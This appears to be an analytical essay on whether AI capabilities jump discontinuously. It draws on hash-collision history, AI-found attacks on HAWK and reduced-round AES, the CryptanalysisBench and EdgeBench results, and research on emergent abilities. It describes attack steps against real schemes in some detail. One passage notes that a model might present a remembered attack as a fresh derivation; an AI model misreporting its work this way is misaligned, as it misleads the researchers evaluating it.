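MD5 was used all over the internet, so breaking it put many systems at risk. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single break invalidates every system built on the broken scheme at once. The number of such systems depends on how popular the scheme was and is not evidence of how many other problems the same idea solves.

In Wang's MD5 collisions, both messages begin with the same text, which limits what an attacker can do with them. Marc Stevens and colleagues later developed chosen-prefix collisions, in which the attacker picks a different beginning for each message and then makes the hashes match. In 2008 researchers used such a collision to forge the credentials of a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' identities. They could then have vouched for any site they liked, which Stevens and colleagues said in principle completely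 undermined the security of HTTPS.

The second attack was used for espionage. The malware Flame, which investigators found in the Middle East in May 2012, infected Windows machines by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had forged the necessary signature with a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time.

Chosen-prefix collisions were a technical advance, but both attacks still relied on one ability, finding collisions in MD5. They did not help anyone forge a SHA-256 signature or factor an RSA key. They did not even let an attacker find a second document with the same hash as an existing one, which is a much harder problem. On a benchmark with one task per cryptographic problem, MD5 would count once, however many computers relied on it. Someone worried about damage may reasonably care more about the number of computers, but enormous consequences alone do not make a break a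 precedent for a jump in aggregate capability.

### Twelve years from paper to collision

SHA-1 is a useful test of the condition because it shared the vulnerable structure, but nobody produced a collision for the full function until 2017. The 2005 attack needed 2^69 computations, more than was practical, and Wang, Yin and Yu produced an actual collision only for a version reduced to 58 steps. Other teams slowly extended this to 75 steps, and in 2013 Stevens published an attack on all 80 that needed an estimated 2^61 computations.

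The SHA-1 attack was harder to carry out than the estimate suggested. The 2017 collision took work equivalent to 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, or about 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 100 years on a single graphics processor. Some of the extra work came from inefficiencies in using graphics processors and in running the search across several data centres. The second of the two message blocks was also much harder than the team had expected from the literature, and at one point a set of equations with no solution threatened the whole project. By then, MD5 collisions had become almost trivial to find. A comparison by Stevens, Karpman and colleagues gives 30 seconds on one smartphone for an MD5 collision and a year on 110 graphics processors for a SHA-1 collision.

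Shared structure determined which hash functions the method weakened, but not how soon anyone could use the result. The episode looks sudden if measured by bits of security lost, because SHA-1 weakened within six months of MD5. It looks less sudden if measured by actual collisions, which researchers produced for MD5 in 2004 but for SHA-1 only in 2017.

Between 2005 and 2013, the estimated work needed to attack SHA-1 fell from 2^69 to 2^61, or about one bit a year. At that rate, the first jump of 11 bits in 2005 equals roughly 11 years of progress, just over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. AI Impacts would instead use the rate before the jump, which was zero for the full SHA-1.

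## HAWK and CryptanalysisBench, 2026: what attacks found by AI show

In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks found by a version of Claude, its general-purpose AI model. This version had already found security holes in a great deal of ordinary software. Unlike the breaks of SIKE, MD5 and SHA-1, these attacks are direct evidence about an AI, but it takes several breaks by the same attacker to start telling its skill apart from the weakness of its targets.

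### The missing symmetry in HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main results by Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on general release. The first is an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that left NIST's competition on 29 July.

HAWK disguises the lattice of all points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key is a 2 × 2 matrix B that describes this lattice by a few short vectors. The public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B. It gives only the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. The entries of B are polynomials in ζ, a complex number whose powers return to 1 after 2n steps. In the versions meant for use, n is 512 or 1024.

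An attacker can forge signatures with any matrix that produces the same Q. The standard approach is to search blocks of the lattice for short vectors, which takes exponentially more computation as block size grows. HAWK's designers calculated that breaking HAWK-512 this way would require blocks of 452 dimensions.

A year before the attack, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, described a shortcut for an attacker who knows an extra symmetry of the disguised grid, meaning a map that moves the points but leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged. The attacker could use this symmetry to recover the key from a lattice of half the size, which would halve the bits of security. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, and according to The Hacker News (2026), van Gent and Pulles did not think their result affected HAWK at the time.

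Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the details of the attack, which goes roughly like this:

1. Replace ζ by −ζ throughout the secret key. This flips the sign of every odd power and turns B into a second matrix, τ(B).
2. The matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) measures how much the flip changes the key. The attacker doesn't know V, but V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients follow from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
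3. The new lattice is almost an ordinary grid. An algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, can therefore find its shortest vectors by searching at most n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time, which is 257 for HAWK-512.
4. V supplies the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method turns it into a working key.

Earlier attacks on this type of problem all replaced ζ by 1/ζ instead. With that choice, the same construction gives a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions, which helps much less.

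Straznickas and Weis used the attack to recover two keys of HAWK-256, a version the designers published as a practice target. Each recovery took a few hours on a 96-core server. The attack is still far from practical against HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and it does not work on Falcon. The designers withdrew HAWK anyway. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, people can still use HAWK securely, but then it is not efficient enough to compete.

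### How far the model had to go

The researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly advised the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

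Cryptographers had come close, though. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing, and Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded. Other people were also finding attacks at about the same time. On 30 July, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) presented a different attack, which needs searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512. That is halfway between the 513 that Ducas's algorithm alone needs and the 257 that Mythos Preview's attack needs. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Qtonic Quantum, reports that another researcher had drafted a weaker attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 17 July.

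Ducas says that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction. Cong Ling, a cryptographer whose team had worked on two attacks of its own, wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". One of those two attacks would have been much worse for HAWK. In June the team conjectured that it could recover keys in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Markku-Juhani Saarinen spent two days building and testing this attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as he describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at n = 8 and in none of 51 at n = 16, and Saarinen traced the failure to one of the assumptions. AI helped to refute this attack in the same summer that it found another one on HAWK.

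This makes the break less impressive than it sounds in the headline, but still impressive. Specialists had known for a year what kind of symmetry to look for without finding it, and a non-specialist with an AI model found it in less than a week of computing.

### One model, seven targets

The second main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin remains. In the best attacks on seven rounds, the attacker first tabulates the byte sequences that the four middle rounds can produce. They then guess nine bytes of key material, use the guess to strip off the outer rounds, and check whether the result is in the table.

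Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* how Mythos Preview reduced the number of bytes the attack must guess from nine to eight, which means 256 times fewer guesses. AES replaces bytes according to a table that follows an algebraic formula. The model used this formula to construct a fingerprint of each sequence that stays the same whatever the value of the ninth byte. Computing the fingerprint naively would cancel the whole speedup, so the model also had to find faster ways to compute it. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still needs about 2^90 steps and the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

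Anthropic also lists several attacks that it has studied less thoroughly, among them one on LEA, a cipher for small devices. In bits, Mythos Preview's results look like this:

| Target | Best attack before | Attack by Mythos Preview | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 | under an hour on a desktop | at least 39 or so |
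| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 | practical | |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 8 to 10 |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | | less than 10 times faster | under 3.3 each |

The figure for LEA assumes sixteen cores at 3 GHz, which together run about 2^47 clock cycles in an hour. The attack also needs under 2^30 encrypted messages, instead of the 2^98 pairs needed before.

The three rows for HAWK are the clearest evidence that the size of a jump depends on the target. They come from the same model, the same 60 hours and the same idea, yet the loss ranges from 26 to 106 bits. The attack cuts the number of dimensions by a fairly constant proportion, so a longer key loses more bits. Even for a single key size, the loss depends on how it is calculated. Straznickas and Weis can prove a loss of 42 bits for HAWK-512, while their heuristic estimate, which follows the methodology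 of HAWK's designers, is 69.

The amount of effort doesn't explain the differences either, since the AES attack also cost about $100,000 and gained less than ten bits. Earlier attacks on AES allow a rough estimate of that gain in years of progress. Attacks on seven rounds improved from 2^116 in 2010 to 2^99 in 2013, or nearly six bits a year, and then the record at this amount of data stood for 13 years. At the 2010–2013 rate, the new gain equals less than two years of progress. If the earlier gain is spread over 2010 to 2026, the new gain equals about seven to nine years. AI Impacts would subtract the 13 years since the last record, so it would find no discontinuity.

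The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a contest to break small versions of McEliece, a code-based scheme, and labelled each one with the bits of work a naive search would take. By the deadline in May 2024, the highest label anyone had broken was 83. In 2026 Saarinen used an attack from AI experiments to break the version labelled 252, which is 169 bits above the 2024 record, in about six minutes on a laptop. But the version labelled 129 took four and a half hours on a server, so the labels don't measure difficulty for this attack, which works well only for particular parameters.

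### Green's reading

Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, called the HAWK result very meaningful because HAWK had stood a real chance of becoming a standard. Green considered the AES attack a small improvement on work from 2013, and it was unclear how real the speed-up was because nobody can run an attack that takes 2^89 operations. Green saw no wildly new mathematics in either result. The HAWK attack applied well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before, which Green thinks AI is especially good at.

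Green also suggests why AI might do better against some schemes than others. Designers make ciphers like AES messy on purpose, so many extra hours of thought may not break them. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure, and too few people have studied these structures to rule out better attacks. HAWK and AES fit this explanation well. LEA doesn't, because it is a cipher like AES, yet its shortened version lost about 39 bits. How much a scheme has already been studied probably matters too. AES has received more scrutiny than almost any other algorithm, and Anthropic expects less-studied ciphers to contain weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

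Green thinks the bottleneck is now checking results, because models produce real ones but are even better at producing ones that only look real. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack was harder to check. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They proved part of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and ran the complete attack on a toy version of the cipher. If results that are easy to check become public sooner, the list of known AI breaks will over-represent attacks that can actually be run.

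### Adding the failures

Mythos Preview made progress on all seven of these targets, but Anthropic doesn't say how many others it failed on. CryptanalysisBench, a test by Fluri and colleagues, does report failures, including that no model broke SIKE. The benchmark and Anthropic's HAWK and AES attacks came from separate projects, and Fluri and colleagues tested a different model, Mythos 5. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) mistakenly states that Anthropic found the attacks by using the benchmark on Mythos Preview.

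CryptanalysisBench has 191 tasks, each about one real scheme. Most of the schemes are losing entries from NIST competitions. The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes, of which four have known attacks that are too slow for the first tier and the rest have no known practical attacks. Because many schemes in the second tier may be unbreakable in practice, most also come in three weakened versions.

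A model gets the source code and documentation of a cryptographic scheme. It has two hours to submit a program that wins a formal game against the scheme, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. The secrets are in a separate container that the model cannot read, and the program must then win again against fresh keys. In games where guessing would win half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts. Each model has two tries at a task and gets credit if either works.

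| Model | First tier (of 49) | Second tier, any version (of 142) | Hardest weakened versions | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to between 6 and 12 schemes.

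Across both tiers, Mythos 5 broke 103 of the 191 schemes in at least one version, and the runner-up, Opus 4.8, broke 73, a difference of 16 percentage points. One more break on the scale of HAWK would add about half a point, so the averaging reply is right that a single famous break hardly moves the average. But the two models' averages still differ a great deal, because Mythos 5 is better at dozens of schemes that few people have heard of.

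Mythos 5 comes first in every column, but the order of the other models varies. Opus 4.8 is second when any version in the second tier counts, but last on the hardest weakened versions. There are so few models, and most of them are so close together, that a comparison with a general ranking such as the ECI, Epoch AI's score for overall ability, could show little more than whether the same model comes first.

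The results of older Claude models on the first tier are more informative. Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 49 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved nine (18%), and Sonnet 4.6, the next version tested, solved 34 (69%). The jump was this abrupt even though the score averages over 49 different schemes.

The reason seems to be that nearly all the tasks require the model to turn an attack it has identified into working code. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly named the right attack and the exact weakness but couldn't do this. Its successor could, so many tasks became solvable at once. SIKE and its relatives fell together because they shared a weakness. These 49 schemes have very different weaknesses, but exploiting nearly all of them takes the same ability, so the correlation in the averaging formula is high. The ability may have grown more smoothly than the scores, because a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for an attack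 that almost works. If many tasks need about the same level of skill, a moderate improvement can let a model solve all of them.

### What the breaks consisted of

Together, the five models broke 14 second-tier schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited bugs in the published code, and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the other two, against SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design, and Fluri and colleagues believe that nobody had reported either flaw before.

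SpoC encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. It normally scrambles its starting state first, but one variant skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker can request encryptions of an empty message and a single block. The two outputs together reveal the internal state after one reversible scramble, and undoing that scramble gives the key.

SpoC has a 128-bit key and the attack needs two queries, so SpoC lost nearly all its security at once. It lost more bits than HAWK-1024 did by the proven figures. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found the attack independently. Ranking AI systems by the size of their best break would put Sonnet 5, with two hours, ahead of Mythos Preview, with 60 hours.

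KINDI lets two parties agree on a key. Such schemes usually encrypt the decrypted message again and compare the two ciphertexts, to catch an attacker who has altered the original. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof relied on the claim that no two ciphertexts lead to the same key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key, and recovered the secret by watching how the scheme reacted to them.

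The success rate also depends on how much time the models have. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 tasks in the first tier instead of 42. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours, using the attack by Castryck and Decru. In the second tier, it solved 57 tasks that it had failed in two hours, and on about 49 of them the shorter run had already found the weakness. It spent most of the extra time writing, debugging and running the attack. The work on HAWK had even more time, 60 hours, so a two-hour score probably understates what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

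### Memory or reasoning

Most attacks on first-tier schemes are old and public, so a model may have memorized them. Fluri and colleagues read the records of every successful run for signs of recall. About 78% of each model's first-tier successes exploited a flaw in the design rather than a bug in the code, but the researchers could not always tell from the records whether the model had derived the attack or recalled it. While attacking a scheme called TRIAD, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed, then wrote, "But I must work from first principles." A model taking this approach might present a remembered attack as a new derivation.

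They therefore added a control, a signature scheme called AIMer. An efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after all of the models' disclosed training cutoffs. The attacker sees a function's outputs for one secret number under different public settings, and fewer settings make the task harder. The published attack works with as few as 11.

None of the six models in this experiment rediscovered the published attack's main method. Four recovered the secret with simpler algebra when given at least 25 settings, but no model succeeded with 15 or 11. This suggests the models can do real cryptanalysis without a paper to remember, but not as well as the best specialists.

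The control also shows how much luck a single run involves. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both succeeded when allowed 150 settings and when allowed 25, but failed with no limit, even though they could have ignored the extra settings.

### One success and a success rate

Mathematics raises the same difficulty. Anthropic lists several open problems that AI models helped to resolve in the months before the HAWK attack, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the models tried and failed to solve.

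Suppose a company tries a model on a hundred hard problems. If the model has a 1% chance on each, independently, the company still has a 63% chance of at least one success to announce. If the chance is 10%, a success is practically certain. The announcement might be the same in both cases. One success proves that the model can solve a problem of this kind at least once, at roughly the stated cost. That is enough for an attacker who needs only one break, but it is very little evidence that the model would solve the next problem.

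A success rate helps predict how a model will do on the next problem if that problem comes from a similar pool. Mythos 5 solved 86% of the test's first tier but found genuine design flaws in only two of the 142 schemes in the second. How good a rate is also depends on how hard the problems are, so 10% would be dismal on a school exam but remarkable on open research problems.

Neither kind of evidence covers unrelated skills, because that would require measuring how those skills vary with cryptanalysis. Some connection is plausible, since Saarinen attributes the models' sudden improvement at cryptography partly to step-by-step reasoning, the use of mathematical software, very broad reading and heavy spending on training, none of which is specific to ciphers. But Saarinen also credits training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which suits mathematics and cryptanalysis unusually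 well. Green, who uses the models for research, finds that a model can suddenly stop being useful within one line of work. Success at cryptanalysis is probably decent evidence about other tasks whose answers a computer can check, and weaker evidence about tasks where even experts take a long time to tell a good answer from a bad one.

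## Three-digit addition and EdgeBench: abrupt skills inside smooth averages

The averaging reply allows a single skill to improve abruptly, as long as the average over many skills improves smoothly. Language models showed this pattern years before they could attack ciphers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with under 6 billion parameters added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion version and 80% for the full model, which has 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the full model also got every two-digit addition right, while the 13-billion version got about half.

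Overall prediction error fell smoothly over the same range. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss measures its average error. Loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same proportion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly without visibly changing the overall loss.

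*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers have argued ever since about whether such leaps are real.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute most of the leaps to how people score answers. Suppose an answer takes L steps, the model independently gets each step right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The model then succeeds with probability p^L. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate on a ten-step answer rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

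| Chance of getting each step right | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The model almost always fails the 30-step task until p passes 0.90, and then it quickly masters it. The average in the last column rises more evenly because results on the three tasks start to improve at different values of p.

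The formula explains much of the leap in addition. If the sum has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently, 1% accuracy on whole answers means getting each digit right about 32% of the time. For 8% the figure is 53%, and for 80% it is 95%. From 6 to 13 billion parameters is roughly one doubling, and from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 20 percentage points in the first doubling and by 11 points per doubling after that, so it rose more slowly while accuracy on whole answers jumped from 8% to 80%. The calculation is rough because some sums have three digits and errors in neighbouring digits are related.

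Schaeffer and colleagues ran a similar check on real outputs. They gave four sizes of GPT-3 two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, then counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. By that measure, improvement with model size was fairly steady instead of sudden. Small models that had seemed to score zero also did better than chance when tested on enough questions. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. The team also created jumps on purpose, using networks that compress and reconstruct images. The networks improved smoothly with size, but the number of images they reconstructed to within a chosen error jumped.

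Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where Wei's team had found sharp jumps even with partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out such cases, since they claimed only that some published jumps were products of the analysis.

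Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on what the answer is for. Someone adding up invoices needs the whole sum to be right, and an attacker needs a key that works. For them the change from failure to success is abrupt, even if the skill behind it grew steadily. Partial credit is mainly useful for forecasting, because it can show progress before the first complete success.

The scoring objection also creates a problem for the averaging reply, because an average over many tasks can jump as sharply as a single task. Suppose a benchmark has a hundred different ten-step tasks, and one general ability determines p on all of them. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average rises from 11% to 60%, exactly as each task does. Averaging smooths the curve in the table only because the tasks differ in length. A similar effect may explain the leap between two successive Claude models on CryptanalysisBench.

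### Training the same model many times

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) offers a third explanation. Researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the results. Zhao's team trained hundreds of small models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

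At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was that models with one or two layers always failed, and successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. So there was a real minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

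The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so the split is not a product of all-or-nothing scoring. They then moved closer to a real language model by erasing the top layers of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. A version three times as large reached that level in every run with 10%.

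This partly reconciles the two camps. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that something changes smoothly, and in these experiments the probability that training succeeds does. Each individual model, however, either has the skill or lacks it. A company usually trains a very large model only once, so it may see a sudden jump where an average over many runs would have shown a gradual rise. Nobody has retrained a frontier model 80 times to check whether the pattern holds there.

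Studies that compare many models tend to find gradual improvement. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang, who compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve curves showed a sharp transition. We would expect this if such comparisons average over lucky and unlucky runs. But the models also differ in training data and methods, which would blur a threshold even if every model family had one.

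### How many leaps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for smooth loss that takes leaps as its starting point. They assume that a model learns skills whole, so that it either has a skill or lacks it, and they call these skills quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a small algorithm. Models learn the most often used skills first, and frequency of use follows a power law. The k-th skill is useful on a share of the text equal to

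p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on exactly one skill. The average error on such a prediction is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its overall error is

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

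For large n, an integral approximates the sum of k^−(α+1) over all the remaining skills, and it equals n^−α/α. Therefore

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The remaining error falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills learned. This is a smooth power law even though the model learns every skill in a single step, because each new skill removes only about α/n of the remaining error. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for language models. With that exponent, a model with a thousand skills would remove less than a hundredth of a per cent of its remaining error by learning one more. It would need over 4,000 times as many skills to halve that error.

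If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its size, so error falls as the same power of size. If a model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require larger datasets, and error falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)).

The model also predicts that a task will improve suddenly if it depends on one skill or on skills close together in the learning order, and gradually if its skills are spread across that order.

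### How well the evidence supports this

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. A small neural network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its overall error followed a power law. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had chosen subtask frequencies that followed a power law.

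The evidence from real language models is much weaker. The team looked at how Pythia, a family of openly available models, predicted individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. That fits the theory only if most predictions depend on several skills, and it is also consistent with models having no discrete skills. To estimate how often models use each skill, the team grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them. The measured exponent of the loss implies that group sizes should fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the actual slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so a wide range of slopes would have passed the test. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete.

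Some later researchers have extended the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why a larger language model gains less when fresh text is scarce, because size and data together limit how many skills a language model can learn. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain how an architecture that can solve a few more kinds of problem might improve overall loss smoothly. But the predicted exponents don't always match. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training. An alternative, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes, seems to come closer.

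The assumption that skills are independent has held up worst. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models from four families performed on 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires changing the verb form and capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three before both. Different models also learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, although they had trained on different data. The correlation largely disappeared when the team measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy.

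A sudden jump in performance may follow gradual learning inside the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models slowly build up internal features that do not yet improve their answers, and then master the whole task at once. But smooth averages can also hide sudden learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average.

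This evidence makes it quite plausible that many leaps underlie the smooth loss of language models, but whether all learning consists of leaps remains open. For the averaging reply, it matters more whether skills depend on each other. In the original model, a skill can reduce error only on its own small share of the text. If other skills build on it, learning it can also make those skills learnable and so reduce error on much more of the text.

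### EdgeBench: 134 tasks over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance's research group Seed published on 7 July, is a much larger test of averaging. The benchmark has 134 tasks in six families: science and machine learning, software engineering, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics, and games. Human experts averaged 57 hours per task. An AI agent works on each task for at least twelve hours. It can test its work locally and submit versions to a separate judge, which scores them and returns feedback. The team ran five models three times on each task, and the experiments as a whole took about 38,000 hours.

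Scores on some individual tasks climb steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 noticeably improved on its best score. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent improved its estimate of how the source had moved and its score on that component rose from 64 to 89. The component makes up 30% of the task, so the task score rose by about seven points, which raises an average over 134 tasks by 0.06 points.

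The averages are very smooth. For each model, the average score after t hours closely follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. The fit has an average R² of 0.998, so the curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score over time. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted scores for the rest of the twelve hours to within one point. The fit error fell steadily as the team averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134.

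The high R² is less surprising than it looks because each score is the best result so far, so the curve can never fall, and a rising curve is fairly easy to fit with three adjustable numbers. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the chosen curve. Even a straight line in the logarithm of time had a typical error of only 0.72 points. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that the average is smooth than that it follows this particular formula.

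### Why the average comes out smooth

The ByteDance team derives the curve from a picture of how agents make progress. A task consists of many small units of score. Units that an agent has already unlocked help it to unlock others, in the way that a working program makes it easier to find the remaining bugs. Let x be the share of the score that the agent has unlocked. If every unlocked unit helps every locked one about equally, the rate of progress is proportional to both the unlocked share and the locked share:

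dx/du = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be done. The variable u measures progress through increasingly hard parts of the task. If each level of difficulty contains several times as much to search as the last, an agent searching at a constant speed takes several times as long to finish it. Then u grows with the logarithm of time, and solving the equation gives the S-curve.

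The team checked that agents build on earlier work. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 points when it worked for twelve hours without a break, and 36.1 when it started from scratch every two hours and kept only its best result.

A single task still moves in steps, because it has a limited number of units and some are large. To get a smooth curve for the whole benchmark, the derivation assumes that large units don't dominate the average and that no bottleneck separates one part of a task from another. The curve's exact shape depends on two further assumptions, that the tasks reach their halfway points at about the same time and that they progress at similar speeds. If the tasks' timing varies widely, the average can still be smooth, but it won't necessarily follow this formula.

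The tasks can share a halfway point even though a smooth average requires leaps at different times, because the leaps within each task can scatter around that point. For example, a hundred runs can all be half finished after two hours even though no two made their big discovery in the same minute.

The derivation also shows how smoothness can fail. The ByteDance team expects scores to stay flat for a long time and rise late when a task contains bottlenecks or long chains of prerequisites. If large score units make up much of the benchmark, the average itself may jump.

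### From hours within a run to years of AI development

EdgeBench tests the averaging reply under nearly ideal conditions. Each run has its own container, so an agent cannot pass an idea to an agent working on another task. The model also stays the same for the whole twelve hours. At any given moment, leaps in different tasks are therefore almost unrelated, so the correlation in the averaging formula is close to zero.

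When a company releases a new model, all the tasks get it on the same day. Whatever the company has improved can affect every task at once. The benchmark's own results show this for two OpenAI models whose safety reports came out seven weeks apart, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April:

| Family | GPT-5.4 after 12 hours | GPT-5.5 after 12 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 33.5 | 44.3 | 10.8 |
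| Software engineering | 54.1 | 65.0 | 10.9 |
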